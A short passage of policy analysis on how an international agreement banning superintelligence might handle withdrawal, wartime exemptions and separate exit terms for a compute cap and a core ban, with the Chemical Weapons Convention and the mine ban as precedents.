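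This argument depends on nobody being able to control a superintelligence. A government that disagreed might regard it as a decisive weapon and see complying with the ban as surrender. Treaty wording cannot settle that disagreement, so governments would probably need shared evidence about whether a superintelligence could be controlled before they trusted a wartime ban.

States may also refuse to join an agreement that they cannot leave when attacked. Finke expects a party to be more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty, especially when others cannot switch off its chips. The mine ban gives this view some support, since its rule against leaving during a war did not keep Ukraine from using mines.

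A treaty can let states withdraw without exempting them from its limits in wartime. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows withdrawal but forbids using chemical weapons even in retaliation, and almost every country has joined it. An AI agreement could let a government at war keep using existing models, defend its networks and temporarily keep inspectors away from sites under attack. It could also allow lawful military action against an enemy's data centre. A threatened government would then have options other than building superintelligence, though the United States and China might still consider them inadequate.

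The exit terms could differ between layers. Finke's four-month period could apply to leaving the compute cap, while a state leaving the core ban could face a longer period and have to surrender its chips. A state that left the cap because of an outsider's new data centre would then still be bound not to build superintelligence. The agreement would need a second, higher training limit for that state, because exceeding the ordinary cap would no longer count as an attempt to build superintelligence.
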